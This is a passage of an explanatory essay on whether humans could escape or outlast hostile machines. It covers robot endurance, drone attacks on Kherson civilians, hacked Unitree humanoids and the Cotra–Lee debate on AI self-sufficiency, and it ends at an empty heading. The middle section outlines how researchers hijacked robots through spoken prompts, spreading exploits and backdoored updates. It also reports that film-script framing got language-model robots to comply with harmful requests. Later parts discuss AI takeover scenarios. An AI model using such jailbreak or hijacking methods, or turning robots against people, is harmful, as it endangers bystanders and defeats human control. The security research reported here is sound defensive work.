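Four-legged robots can go much farther than two-legged ones. RAIBO2, a dog-like robot from the university KAIST, ran a marathon in South Korea in November 2024 on a single charge. It ran alongside people on a hilly public road and finished in just under 4 hours and 20 minutes. Techno-Science's *This robot dog completed an entire marathon on a single charge* (2026) reports that it used 1,280 watt-hours, or about 30 per kilometre.

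Engineers compare such machines by their cost of transport, which is energy used divided by weight times distance. Live Science's *South Korean 'robot dog' became first to run a marathon* (2026) gives RAIBO2's as 0.25, compared with a human benchmark of 0.37. The robot could travel up to 67 kilometres on straight paths. Most people could not run that far, or even complete a marathon at RAIBO2's pace.

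An earlier attempt had ended after about 37 kilometres when the battery ran out, partly because the robot kept changing pace to match nearby runners. A person might drain a pursuing robot's battery by speeding up and slowing down, but would also get tired sooner.

### People, sleep and spare batteries

A kilogram of human body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours, roughly ten times as much as the H1's battery, although muscles turn only about a quarter of it into movement. A healthy adult can walk 30 or 40 kilometres in a day with little food and do the same the next day. No humanoid in TrendForce's figures could do this on one charge.

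But people have to sleep. Someone who walks 40 kilometres and then rests until the next morning has averaged only 1.7 kilometres an hour over the whole day. A robot that could keep going day and night would match this at a very slow walk, but it would need fresh batteries along the way and would have to keep finding the person's trail.

Robots are becoming less dependent on people for charging. At the 2026 half-marathon, crews changed batteries in less than ten seconds without restarting the robot, which used to take several minutes. UBTech's Walker S2 can already replace its own battery, according to iXBT Live's *Agility Robotics оснащает своего робота новыми аккумуляторами*. Digit 5, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, will work for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging. Its predecessor spent about a third of the day at the charger. Agility plans to deliver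 the first Digit 5 robots with this battery in the first half of 2027.

Both approaches still tie the robot to a place. A robot that has to return to the same charger can go only half its range away from it, so one with a range of 10 kilometres can patrol a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres. A person could walk from the centre to the edge in an hour. A robot that did not need to come back could go twice as far, but it would stop there unless something brought it another battery.

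Waiting is therefore still good advice for someone already outside that circle, or whose pursuer can't recharge. It is much less reliable near a working charger, and it fails if the robots can take turns, because one can keep watch while another charges. Whether the robots would wear out over months is a separate problem.

People could defeat robots in a warehouse with a few charging stations by controlling access to the chargers, as BBC Science Focus suggested. In a city, a robot with a suitable cable might use any wall socket. The robot DRC-HUBO moved a plug from one socket to another, slowly, in 2015. A household socket can supply around 2 kilowatts, enough to recharge a typical humanoid in about an hour if its battery can take the current. People could cut off the electricity to the whole district, but they would lose their own lights, heating and phone chargers too.

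## Armed drones in Ukraine: machines that people cannot outwalk

Since July 2024, Russian soldiers have used small drones to chase and attack civilians in and around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine. People steer the drones and choose the targets, so the attacks are not a robot uprising. But they show how people on foot fare against a machine that can fly, which the Beijing races could not test.

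### Pursuit along the Dnipro

Ukraine retook Kherson in November 2022, and Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River, which has separated the two armies there since. For *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a UN investigation, interviewed 91 people from the area and identified the locations shown in 124 published videos of attacks. It documented attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river bank. The Commission's second report, in October 2025, extended the area to more than 300 kilometres across three regions. Local authorities reported more than 200 civilians killed and more than 2,000 injured there since July 2024.

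The operators watched live video from the drones, and most of the attacks in the first report took place in daylight, so the operators could see that their targets were civilians. The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population.

Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not answer its questions. Russian authorities accuse Ukraine of similar attacks on civilians in occupied territory, which the Commission could not enter to check. UN monitors did find some casualties there. According to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), 89 per cent of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025 were in territory under Ukrainian control and the rest in occupied areas.

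Many victims told the Commission that a drone had appeared overhead, followed them, sometimes over a long distance, and dropped explosives. In September 2024 a 23-year-old woman was cycling towards the centre of Kherson when she noticed a drone behind her. She tried to get away, but an explosive landed nearby and injured her leg. In January 2025 a 33-year-old man hid from a drone under a tree. It stopped above him, and although he jumped aside just before the explosive fell, he suffered five serious leg wounds. Many victims were older people who had trouble moving quickly.

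Vehicles were no safer, because the operators also attacked cars, buses, taxis and ambulances. As buses and taxis stopped running, more people had to travel on foot. One man who was injured in an attack on his house walked for about two hours, covered in blood, to a place where an ambulance could collect him.

The Commission says the attacks drove thousands of people to leave and almost emptied some places. In its press release, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025), a woman who left Antonivka says the buses had stopped, the shops had closed and three to five drones were coming every hour. In ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026), a regional official says almost 80 per cent of Kherson's pre-war population of about 283,000 has gone. That figure includes people who fled the invasion in 2022, so drones account for only part of it. Most of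 those who stayed near the river are old, cannot move easily, lack the means to leave or have relatives to look after.

Leaving worked for people who could get far enough away, but it was also what the attackers wanted. For months, channels linked to Russian drone units on the messaging service Telegram told residents to get out, and the Commission found a coordinated policy of driving them from the area. When the attacker wants the place rather than the people, those who escape save their lives but lose their city, which is not the victory that the walk-away argument depends on.

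### The toll in 2026

These drones have become more dangerous to civilians since the Commission's reports. A separate UN body, the Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, counts the casualties it can verify. Its *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reported that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in June than in any earlier month since the full-scale invasion. Danielle Bell, the Mission's head, said many people who had fled the front line described feeling hunted while shopping for food or walking the dog.

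Short-range drones killed 87 civilians and injured 475 in September, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026). In October they killed 68 and injured 380, the Mission reported in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Between February 2022 and April 2025, they had killed about ten people a month, or 395 in total.

Most civilian casualties now come from weapons other than short-range drones, which accounted for 19 per cent in October. Missiles and long-range drones, which can hit cities far from the front, accounted for 55 per cent. Counting all weapons, the Mission verified 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured from January to October 2026, 63 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

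### Why a head start hardly helps

An ordinary camera drone can fly at 50 kilometres an hour or more. At that speed it would catch the jogger with a kilometre's start in a minute and a half, while the half-marathon robot would need almost four minutes on a clear road.

Loose rock, stairs and locked gates would slow or stop a humanoid robot, but a drone flies over them. In Kherson, drones cross a wide river that has kept the front line in almost the same place for years.

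It is also harder to hide from a camera in the air. Suppose a drone is at height *h*, at a horizontal distance *d* from a wall of height *w*. The wall hides a strip of ground behind it with a width of

*wd*/(*h* − *w*)

If the drone is 100 metres up and 50 metres away, a 2-metre wall hides a strip about 1 metre wide, and the strip disappears as the drone moves overhead. A humanoid with its camera 1.6 metres above the ground could not see over the wall. The drone therefore removes what was probably the jogger's best chance against the racing robot, getting out of its sight.

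Small drones have short flight times, which fits Munroe's argument about fuel. But a drone that explodes on impact doesn't have to fly back, so it can use its whole charge on the way out. It doesn't need repairs either, though someone has to build its replacement.

These drones are cheap to replace. Many of those in the Commission's first report were commercial models that Russian forces had modified to drop explosives. JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine* (2026) reported that the UN's humanitarian chief travelled to Kherson in August 2026 along a road that local people call the "Road of Death", and said that "easily available means to kill are outstripping accountability".

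No reliable count of the world's drones exists, but there are figures for Ukraine's Kherson region. Its governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, said Russian forces sent 97,000 attack drones against it in 2025 and Ukrainian defences destroyed 93,000 of them, according to Censor.NET's *Three-level system of protection against Russian drones has been created*. The attacks killed 130 people and injured 1,195. These wartime figures come from one side and are hard to check. If they are roughly right, the region faced about 266 drones a day, and about 11 of them got past the defences.

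A defence that stops 96 per cent of attacking drones is still likely to let one through if enough are sent, just as a robot that keeps trying a door handle is likely to open it eventually. If each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others, at least one in a group of 25 will get through 64 per cent of the time, and an army with cheap drones can afford to lose the rest.

### Shelter, nets and jamming

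Distance is the surest protection, since no drone can attack beyond its range. Some residents stayed in Kherson region but moved farther from the river. However, by 2025 people were reporting more strikes away from the riverfront, so a safe distance may become unsafe within a year.

A solid building is usually the best hope for someone already in danger. In August 2024 a man in a courtyard in Kherson heard a drone, ran indoors at once and survived, but his 54-year-old neighbour did not get inside in time and died. Natalia Sergienko, a humanitarian worker, told ABC News that in 2026 she heard a drone behind her and ran until she found a basement. She had only seconds, because residents get no official warning when small drones cross the river.

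An ordinary house is less safe than a basement, and a strong roof matters more than a locked door. Drones have hit roofs, windows and balconies and set many homes on fire. A woman in the village of Veletenske hid in her garage from a drone, but an explosive hit the roof and injured her. Two more drones struck her house later that day, and she moved out.

People cannot stay indoors indefinitely either. Attacks on power lines, water installations and repair crews have made some places very hard to live in, and most shops have closed. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show that somebody lived there.

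Nets let people move about more safely. Ukraine had put up anti-drone protection along more than 2,200 kilometres of roads near the front by November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *The Distance from Kyiv to Paris*. Kherson region had more than 207 kilometres of it by June, Ukraine's prime minister said in Censor.NET's *Anti-drone defences have already been deployed along nearly 900 kilometres of roads* (2026). Prokudin says workers remove drones from the nets every day, which suggests the nets work, but each net protects only the road beneath it.

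Jamming drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. Like cutting a robot's network link, it helps only against machines that depend on the link. More of the drones over Kherson now receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which is difficult to jam. A drone that could find and follow people by itself wouldn't need a link to a pilot.

Bad weather once gave people some protection from drones. Residents told the Commission that they went out on cloudy days or stayed under trees, though one woman said that drones attacked people anyway. By October 2025, victims and witnesses were reporting drone activity at night and in bad weather too.

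A person alone can run for a basement or leave the area, but nets, jammers and the concrete shelters on Kherson's streets need a working state with engineers and money. People who argue that we could walk away from robots usually picture one person and one robot, so they overlook this kind of help, which has probably saved many lives in Ukraine. They also overlook that an attack might disable the state that provides it.

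### The people behind the machines

The comparison with a robot uprising is seriously limited because people build these drones, carry them to the front, arm them, launch them and choose the victims. If those people stopped, the attacks would stop. During a temporary ceasefire in October 2026 around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, the Mission documented no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, though mines continued to cause some.

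Kherson is therefore good evidence that some machines can catch people, but no evidence that machines would want to or could organise it. Even someone who took over the drones through a software flaw would need people to arm and launch them. A sceptic can fairly say that the drones are dangerous because an army operates them. But this reassurance relies on who controls the machines, whereas the original one relied on the machines being slow or clumsy.

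Software can take over a pilot's work in stages. Ordinary camera drones already hold themselves steady in the wind, and some can follow a person the user selects on a screen. An autonomous weapon, as diplomats and campaigners use the term, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already using such weapons on the battlefield.

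The evidence for attacks by drones that choose their own targets is much thinner than for piloted attacks. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, and it can be hard to tell from a video or a wreck whether a person or a program chose the target. The Commission describes the short-range drones in its Kherson cases as remotely piloted, and says all the types involved carried cameras that sent live pictures to an operator. So human pilots carried out the best-documented pursuits of civilians.

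More autonomy would make escape harder, because jamming the link to the pilot would no longer help and the number of drones hunting at once would no longer depend on the number of trained pilots. Autonomy would also remove a person who might refuse to attack, though it is doubtful how much protection that person provides, since the pilots in Kherson attacked people they could see were civilians.

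### Munroe's other worry

Randall Munroe imagined machines turning on everyone in a 2012 piece, but his March 2018 comic shows a different danger. The comic, transcribed in explain xkcd's *Robot Future*, is a timeline that starts at the present. AI first becomes able to control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots", then later becomes self-aware and rebels. Munroe labels the period after the rebellion as the part that lots of people seem to worry about. He worries about the period between these two events, when someone still controls the swarms.

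The comic's hover text adds that we already live in a world of flying robots that kill people, and ends, "I worry about who the machines give power to." Explain xkcd's contributors could still describe combat drones as not yet autonomous when they wrote their commentary.

Munroe's worry does not depend on robots having a motive, so the objections of Whitby and Oliver and of Brooks do not apply to it. The use of drones in Kherson fits this worry fairly well, except that those drones still need many human pilots. The dictators Toby Ord describes had to persuade millions of people to fight for them, and those people could desert or change sides. A ruler with an autonomous swarm would need far fewer followers, though some would still have to build and supply it.

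The comic does not rule out rebellion as a concern. The two dangers are connected, because an AI system that turned against its owners would be much more dangerous if armies had already built swarms it could use.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The convention already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

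The word "instrument" leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The experts are also to make recommendations on that, including whether the result should be a binding protocol to the convention. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate".

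The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The agreement falls well short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought by the end of 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described the Geneva mandate as watered down.

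The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would stop armies from using autonomous drones to pursue civilians, if they obeyed it.

It would probably not cover the drones in the Commission's Kherson cases, because human pilots chose the targets. Those attacks are already illegal, since deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime whatever the weapon.

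## Hacked humanoids: could many robots turn at once?

Each Russian drone over Kherson needs a pilot, so the number of pilots limits how many drones can hunt people at once. In a robot uprising, many machines would have to turn on people without a person steering each one. Sceptics doubt that this could happen, because robots have so many makers and owners. In 2025 DARKNAVY, a security research firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, showed how a hack that takes control of one robot could spread to another.

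### One spoken command

DARKNAVY gave its demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the hackers took full control of an internet-connected robot by speaking to it and exploiting a flaw in its AI agent, the program that turns spoken requests into actions. The robot then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second, offline robot, and within three minutes the hackers controlled that one too. On their order, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin on stage and punched it to the ground.

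The demonstration showed that staying offline doesn't protect a machine from hackers when a hacked robot is close by, though people have usually assumed it does. But it was a controlled test, as Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* notes, and the target could not walk away. Fanatical Futurist identifies the radio link as NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which normally works over only a few centimetres.

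DARKNAVY's researchers presented related work on humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2025. Qu says in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to take over the robot's AI agent and, through it, its underlying computer. Together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this opened a path to any Unitree robot connected to the internet. That is more worrying than the punch in Shanghai, because the attacker could be in another country.

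Shipei Qu also demonstrated a takeover for a reporter, according to *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025). After about a minute, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

The Hamburg researchers also found that they could take over a robot through the radio link to its remote control, and Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware, heise online's *39C3* reports. Unitree had set up a security department earlier that year, but Qiao found that its competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not yet done so.

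### Independent faults and shared ones

Suppose that each of 1,000 robots has a 1 per cent chance of turning on people in a given year, and that the faults are independent. On average, ten robots would turn that year. The chance that all of them would is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Even the chance of 30 or more turning is less than one in a million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 robots run the same software with one flaw, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses it against the whole fleet. The average is still ten robots a year, but the chance that all 1,000 turn is now 1 per cent a year. In most years no robot would turn, so until an attack happened, this fleet would usually have a better safety record than the first one.

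Buying from several makers helps with some of this. The table adds a third fleet, with 200 robots from each of five makers. Each maker's robots have a separate flaw, with a 1 per cent chance of being exploited.

| Fleet of 1,000 robots | Average number that turn each year | Chance that all turn | Chance that at least 200 turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | Practically zero |
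| One shared flaw | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Five makers with separate flaws | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20 |

With five makers, it is far less likely that every robot turns, but more likely that some large group does. Domin hoped his "National Robots" would protect people in this way in Čapek's play. That protection depends on the five flaws coming into use by chance. An attacker who wanted all the robots could collect a flaw for each make and use them on the same day.

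### How a flaw reaches many robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that affected four Unitree models, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that a hacked robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Makris added that an attacker could block software updates, so the owner couldn't install a fix.

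If every hacked robot took over one more every three minutes, roughly the pace in Shanghai, one robot would become 1,024 in half an hour. But that would require a steady supply of vulnerable robots within range, and humanoids are still rare. An infection that spread by Bluetooth would soon run out of robots to infect in most streets, though it might spread further in a warehouse or at a trade fair. The evidence for such spread is also limited. Olivier Laflamme, who published another flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid in August 2026, said that an attack using it could spread from robot to robot, but he had tried this with only two robots in one room, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

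A maker's servers are a more serious shared weakness because they can reach every connected robot, wherever it is. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC at the Czech Technical University, describes remote software updates and sending data back to the maker as standard in humanoids.

One person has already gained control of thousands of household robots by accident. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who works in AI, wanted to drive his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He had an AI coding tool write an app, which gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries (Sims, 2026, *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*). He could steer them and look through their cameras because DJI's servers had checked that he was a genuine customer but not which vacuum was his.

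Another researcher found a similar fault in Shark vacuums. An attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one vacuum to command others in the same region of the cloud service. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 send the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Shark's maker fixed the fault in July 2026, and Modern Robotics says there is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

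These two cases are the best evidence that one flaw can expose thousands of robots at once, but they are poor evidence that thousands could attack at once. The robots were vacuum cleaners, and one person can steer only one or two robots at a time. To use the rest, an attacker would need software that lets each robot find and reach people by itself. Without it, the robots would be little better than Munroe's blind machines.

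An attacker could take over the robots long before using them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in "embodied AI" (AI that acts through a body), describes how an attacker could tamper with a software update or with the data used to train a robot. The robot would behave normally until it saw a particular scene, possibly months later and far away. The tampering could therefore spread slowly among robots and still lead to a sudden attack.

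### Robots that run on language models

In 2026 tests, Barez and his colleagues got several robots controlled by language models to comply with harmful requests through ordinary written messages, without hacking them in the usual sense. The robots refused plainly harmful orders such as "hit that person", but complied when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places to put an explosive device.

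Barez's article does not give success rates, so it is unclear how often the trick worked. A robot that picks out a crowd also can't bomb it unless someone supplies a bomb. Still, the tests show that a robot's refusing a direct order is weak evidence of what it will do when someone words the order differently.

One reason is that developers trained these models to avoid harmful text, but the words describing a physical action often don't show whether it will cause harm. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. Feng and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a robot that reads text around it may mistake the words on a poster for an instruction.

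Shared language models could also weaken the protection that comes from having many robot makers. Unitree's G1 uses a ChatGPT model to interpret spoken commands, according to heise online. If other makers build on the same model, wording that tricks one company's robots may also trick the others'. The flaw would then be in the model developer's product rather than in any robot maker's.

There is some evidence against this. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, found that weaknesses in one type of robot often do not carry over to another, because their bodies, sensors and control programs differ so much. A sentence that gets both a drone and a humanoid to hurt someone would still have to produce two very different sets of movements. The language model is probably the easiest part to attack in the same way across several makes, and the motor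 controls are probably the hardest.

Li and colleagues conclude that current systems "remain fragile". They say it is hard to measure how fragile, because researchers cannot ethically test whether a robot will injure people, and a robot that is safe in simulation may not be safe outside it. The survey also describes an experiment in which one compromised AI agent infected others exponentially fast through the messages they exchanged. Those were software agents, but robots that share messages or memories might have the same problem.

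Feng and colleagues recommend that a language model only propose plans, never drive a robot's motors directly. Separate software would check each plan against fixed limits on speed, force and distance from people, and a simpler backup program would take over if the plan broke a limit. This would have helped against Barez's film script, because the check does not depend on how anyone worded the request. It would help less against DARKNAVY, whose researchers bypassed the language model and changed the program that controls the robot's movements.

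### Patches, switches and different makers

Even if all of this is true, a sceptic could doubt that it would lead to an uprising. Robots come from many makers, and plenty are offline or switched off at any given time. Companies also fix flaws once they hear of them. The engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao that some of the security holes exist because Unitree sells many of its robots to researchers and leaves in remote access that makes them easier to program. Makers of established products such as cars usually turn such features off, so robots may become more secure as the industry matures.

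A maker can repair a flaw in its own servers very quickly. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) reports that DJI's fix reached its vacuums without their owners having to do anything, although it did not take effect everywhere immediately. A maker can therefore protect all its robots through the same connection that exposes them, as long as it finds the flaw before an attacker does.

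Flaws inside the robot take longer to fix. Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Unitree responded better in 2026. Before Laflamme published, it fixed the cloud part of the flaw he had found. It also paid him $6,700, and he praised its quick response. The robot's own software still had no confirmed fix when he published on 27 August, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026). Unitree released a fix five days later, but Laflamme has not checked it.

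The industry as a whole has a weaker record. In December 2026 a group of security researchers called the Robotic Hacking Community published a database of known weaknesses. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots, or about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Attackers could use 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but it had not seen attacks that proved this.

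Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots. Suppose that many robots share a flaw. If half have been patched and a third of the rest are offline, an attacker can still reach 6,000. Patches and disconnection reduce the number of vulnerable robots only in proportion to how many they cover, whereas a mass failure would be practically impossible if robots failed independently. The sceptic's list is therefore a good reason to expect that not every robot would turn, but a weaker reason to expect that only a few would.

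Emergency stops would help if they worked without the robot's software. The humanoid that rushed at Qiao's colleague had stopped responding to its controller, so a stop button on that controller might have done nothing. Spain's cybersecurity agency has warned of flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One flaw lets an attacker on the robot's local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics reports that the agency knew of no fix.

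Barez wants a physical brake that works even when the AI fails, and Li and colleagues recommend mechanical stops and limits on force for the same reason. A switch that cuts the power to the motors would stop a hacked robot as well as a faulty one. But someone has to get close enough to press it, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on them. Each switch also stops only one robot, so stopping 1,000 hacked robots would mean reaching every one of them.

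The sceptic's last point is that humans are behind these attacks. In Shanghai, people found the flaw and ordered the robot to hit the mannequin, just as people choose the targets in Kherson. This is correct, so the demonstrations are not evidence about whether robots would want to revolt, which was the weak point in Kevin Warwick's forecast. But they do show that one hostile controller would be enough to turn many robots against people, without all of the robots wanting to revolt.

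That controller could also be an AI system. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, had found 11 of 21 known flaws, and that they had also found new flaws in widely used software. This work did not involve robots, but an AI system that turned against people could look for flaws in robots much as Makris and Laflamme did, and the robots would not need motives of their own.

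### Europol's picture of 2035

In December 2025, the Innovation Lab at Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report that considers the criminal use of robots. The report imagines a Europe in 2035 with intelligent machines in homes, hospitals, shops and schools. In this scenario, according to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, criminals and terrorists hijack driverless vehicles, drones and humanoids, and police have to deal with crimes committed by robots.

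According to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Europol regards 2022 as the turning point, when organised crime began to use unmanned machines in the air, on the ground and under water. Europol calls this "crime-at-a-distance" and expects the machines to become more numerous, more autonomous and better coordinated.

An opinion column in The American Conservative ridiculed the report as sensationalist. It picked out the more colourful scenarios, such as crowds attacking robots that have taken their jobs and police officers armed with "robo freezer guns", and argued that Europe's police had more urgent threats to spend money on. It was just as scornful of the warnings that followed the GEEKCon demonstration, particularly the suggestion that China's government might use hidden flaws to make household robots kill their owners.

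This criticism is partly mistaken, because Europol presented the scenarios as a foresight exercise, not a firm prediction. As Hart explained in The Verge, they are meant to help police prepare for things that might happen. But the scenarios come without probabilities, so nobody can use them to work out how likely a mass hijacking is, and readers may easily mistake a vivid story for a forecast. The complaint about priorities is more reasonable for humanoids than for drones, which criminals already use. Researchers carried out all the humanoid takeovers described here, and their robots knocked down only dummies.

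## Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee on whether machines could last without us

A hacked humanoid can knock someone down, but it still depends on people to replace its worn joints and run the power station that charges it. If a revolt killed those people or drove them away, the robots would have to do these jobs themselves or eventually stop working. In 2014 Timothy Lee argued in Vox that machines would probably keep depending on humans for energy, raw materials and repair, as Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported.

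### Robots to repair the robots

Lee thought that building robots to look after the machines would lead to an "infinite regress". Robots that could build, repair and supply all the world's machines would be extremely complex, so they would need more robots to service them, and those would need servicing too. He wrote that evolution solved this problem by starting with the cell, a relatively simple unit that copies itself, and that robots had no equivalent.

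The regress is endless only if every robot needs a different and more complicated robot to repair it. But a robot could in principle repair others of its own kind, as doctors treat other doctors. What matters then is how much work the upkeep takes. Suppose that each hour of robot work requires *k* hours of robot labour for upkeep, including spare parts, electricity and the robot's eventual replacement. The upkeep work wears robots out as well, so it needs *k*² hours of upkeep itself, and so on. One hour of useful work therefore takes a total of

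1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

hours. If *k* is 0.2, the total is 1.25 hours, and if *k* is 0.9, it is 10 hours. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the robots wear out faster than they can replace one another, however many there are.

So a chain of repairs can go on forever and still add up to a modest amount of work. Lee's objection still applies in a different form, because *k* might be more than 1 once it includes mining and chip-making. The chain may also include jobs that no robot can do, as it certainly does today.

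In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast an economy run entirely by machines could grow. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs electricity, ore and machining. He replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, which the industries in the tables would have to make, and worked out how fast the system could expand by reinvesting its own output. He calculated that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

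Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed Binder's result. A robot that wore out ten times as fast would cost roughly ten times as much per hour of work, so the result should hold even for fairly fragile robots. By this calculation, *k* is well below 1.

But Binder assumes that AI can already do the work humans do, which Lee doubts. Binder also argues that a few jobs left for humans would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is reasonable while there are people to hire, but if everyone had died, one missing task could stop production.

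### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, with the chips, robots and industry it already had.

To keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could increase their numbers for a while by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines. They would also have to build new buildings and power sources. In the long run, the AIs would need substitutes for scarce materials,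 and ways to cope with their own pollution and with geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies and chip-makers would race to automate as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

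Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone without destroying themselves, but would not have to be self-sufficient to take over. Machines with enough spare parts to run for 30 years would not count as self-sufficient by her test, but they could still outlast most people in hiding.

### Two forecasts

Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation with Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that one would never exist.

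Cotra's forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI "adequate" in a sector once it can produce anything there without people. No major sector has clearly reached this point. A combine harvester greatly increases a farm's output, but it harvests nothing without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up.

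Cotra expects AI research to become adequate within a couple of years, reach parity perhaps a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. By then, she thinks, AI systems could learn physical jobs from far less data than they need today. Automating AI production would then mainly require building enough machines for them to operate.

Lee's experience reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots suggests to him that such things "always take longer than you think they will". So much of the disagreement is about whether much smarter software would shorten the delays that earlier machines faced.

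### Bad bodies or bad brains

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not very useful. Cotra suspects this is mainly because their software is not good enough. If she is right, a software breakthrough could make many existing robots useful almost at once, but if the problem is their bodies, companies will have to build new ones.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a large part of the problem. Like Rodney Brooks, he thinks today's robots fall far short of the human hand's touch and fine control. Collier mentioned that robots might make up for this by combining several kinds of sensor, just as self-driving cars add radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to cameras that are worse than human eyes.

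One way to tell the two explanations apart is to have a person control the robot. If it can then do the job, its body was good enough. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate through machines. He adds that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples support Cotra, though an amputee with a hook still has the rest of a human body, often including another hand.

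Tesla's experience gives Lee some support. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists the robot's hands among the company's unsolved problems, although Tesla has worked on Optimus since 2021 and has a strong incentive to solve them. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Current robot hands are therefore probably a bigger obstacle to repairing delicate equipment than to moving crates or digging up ore.

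### Robots that break

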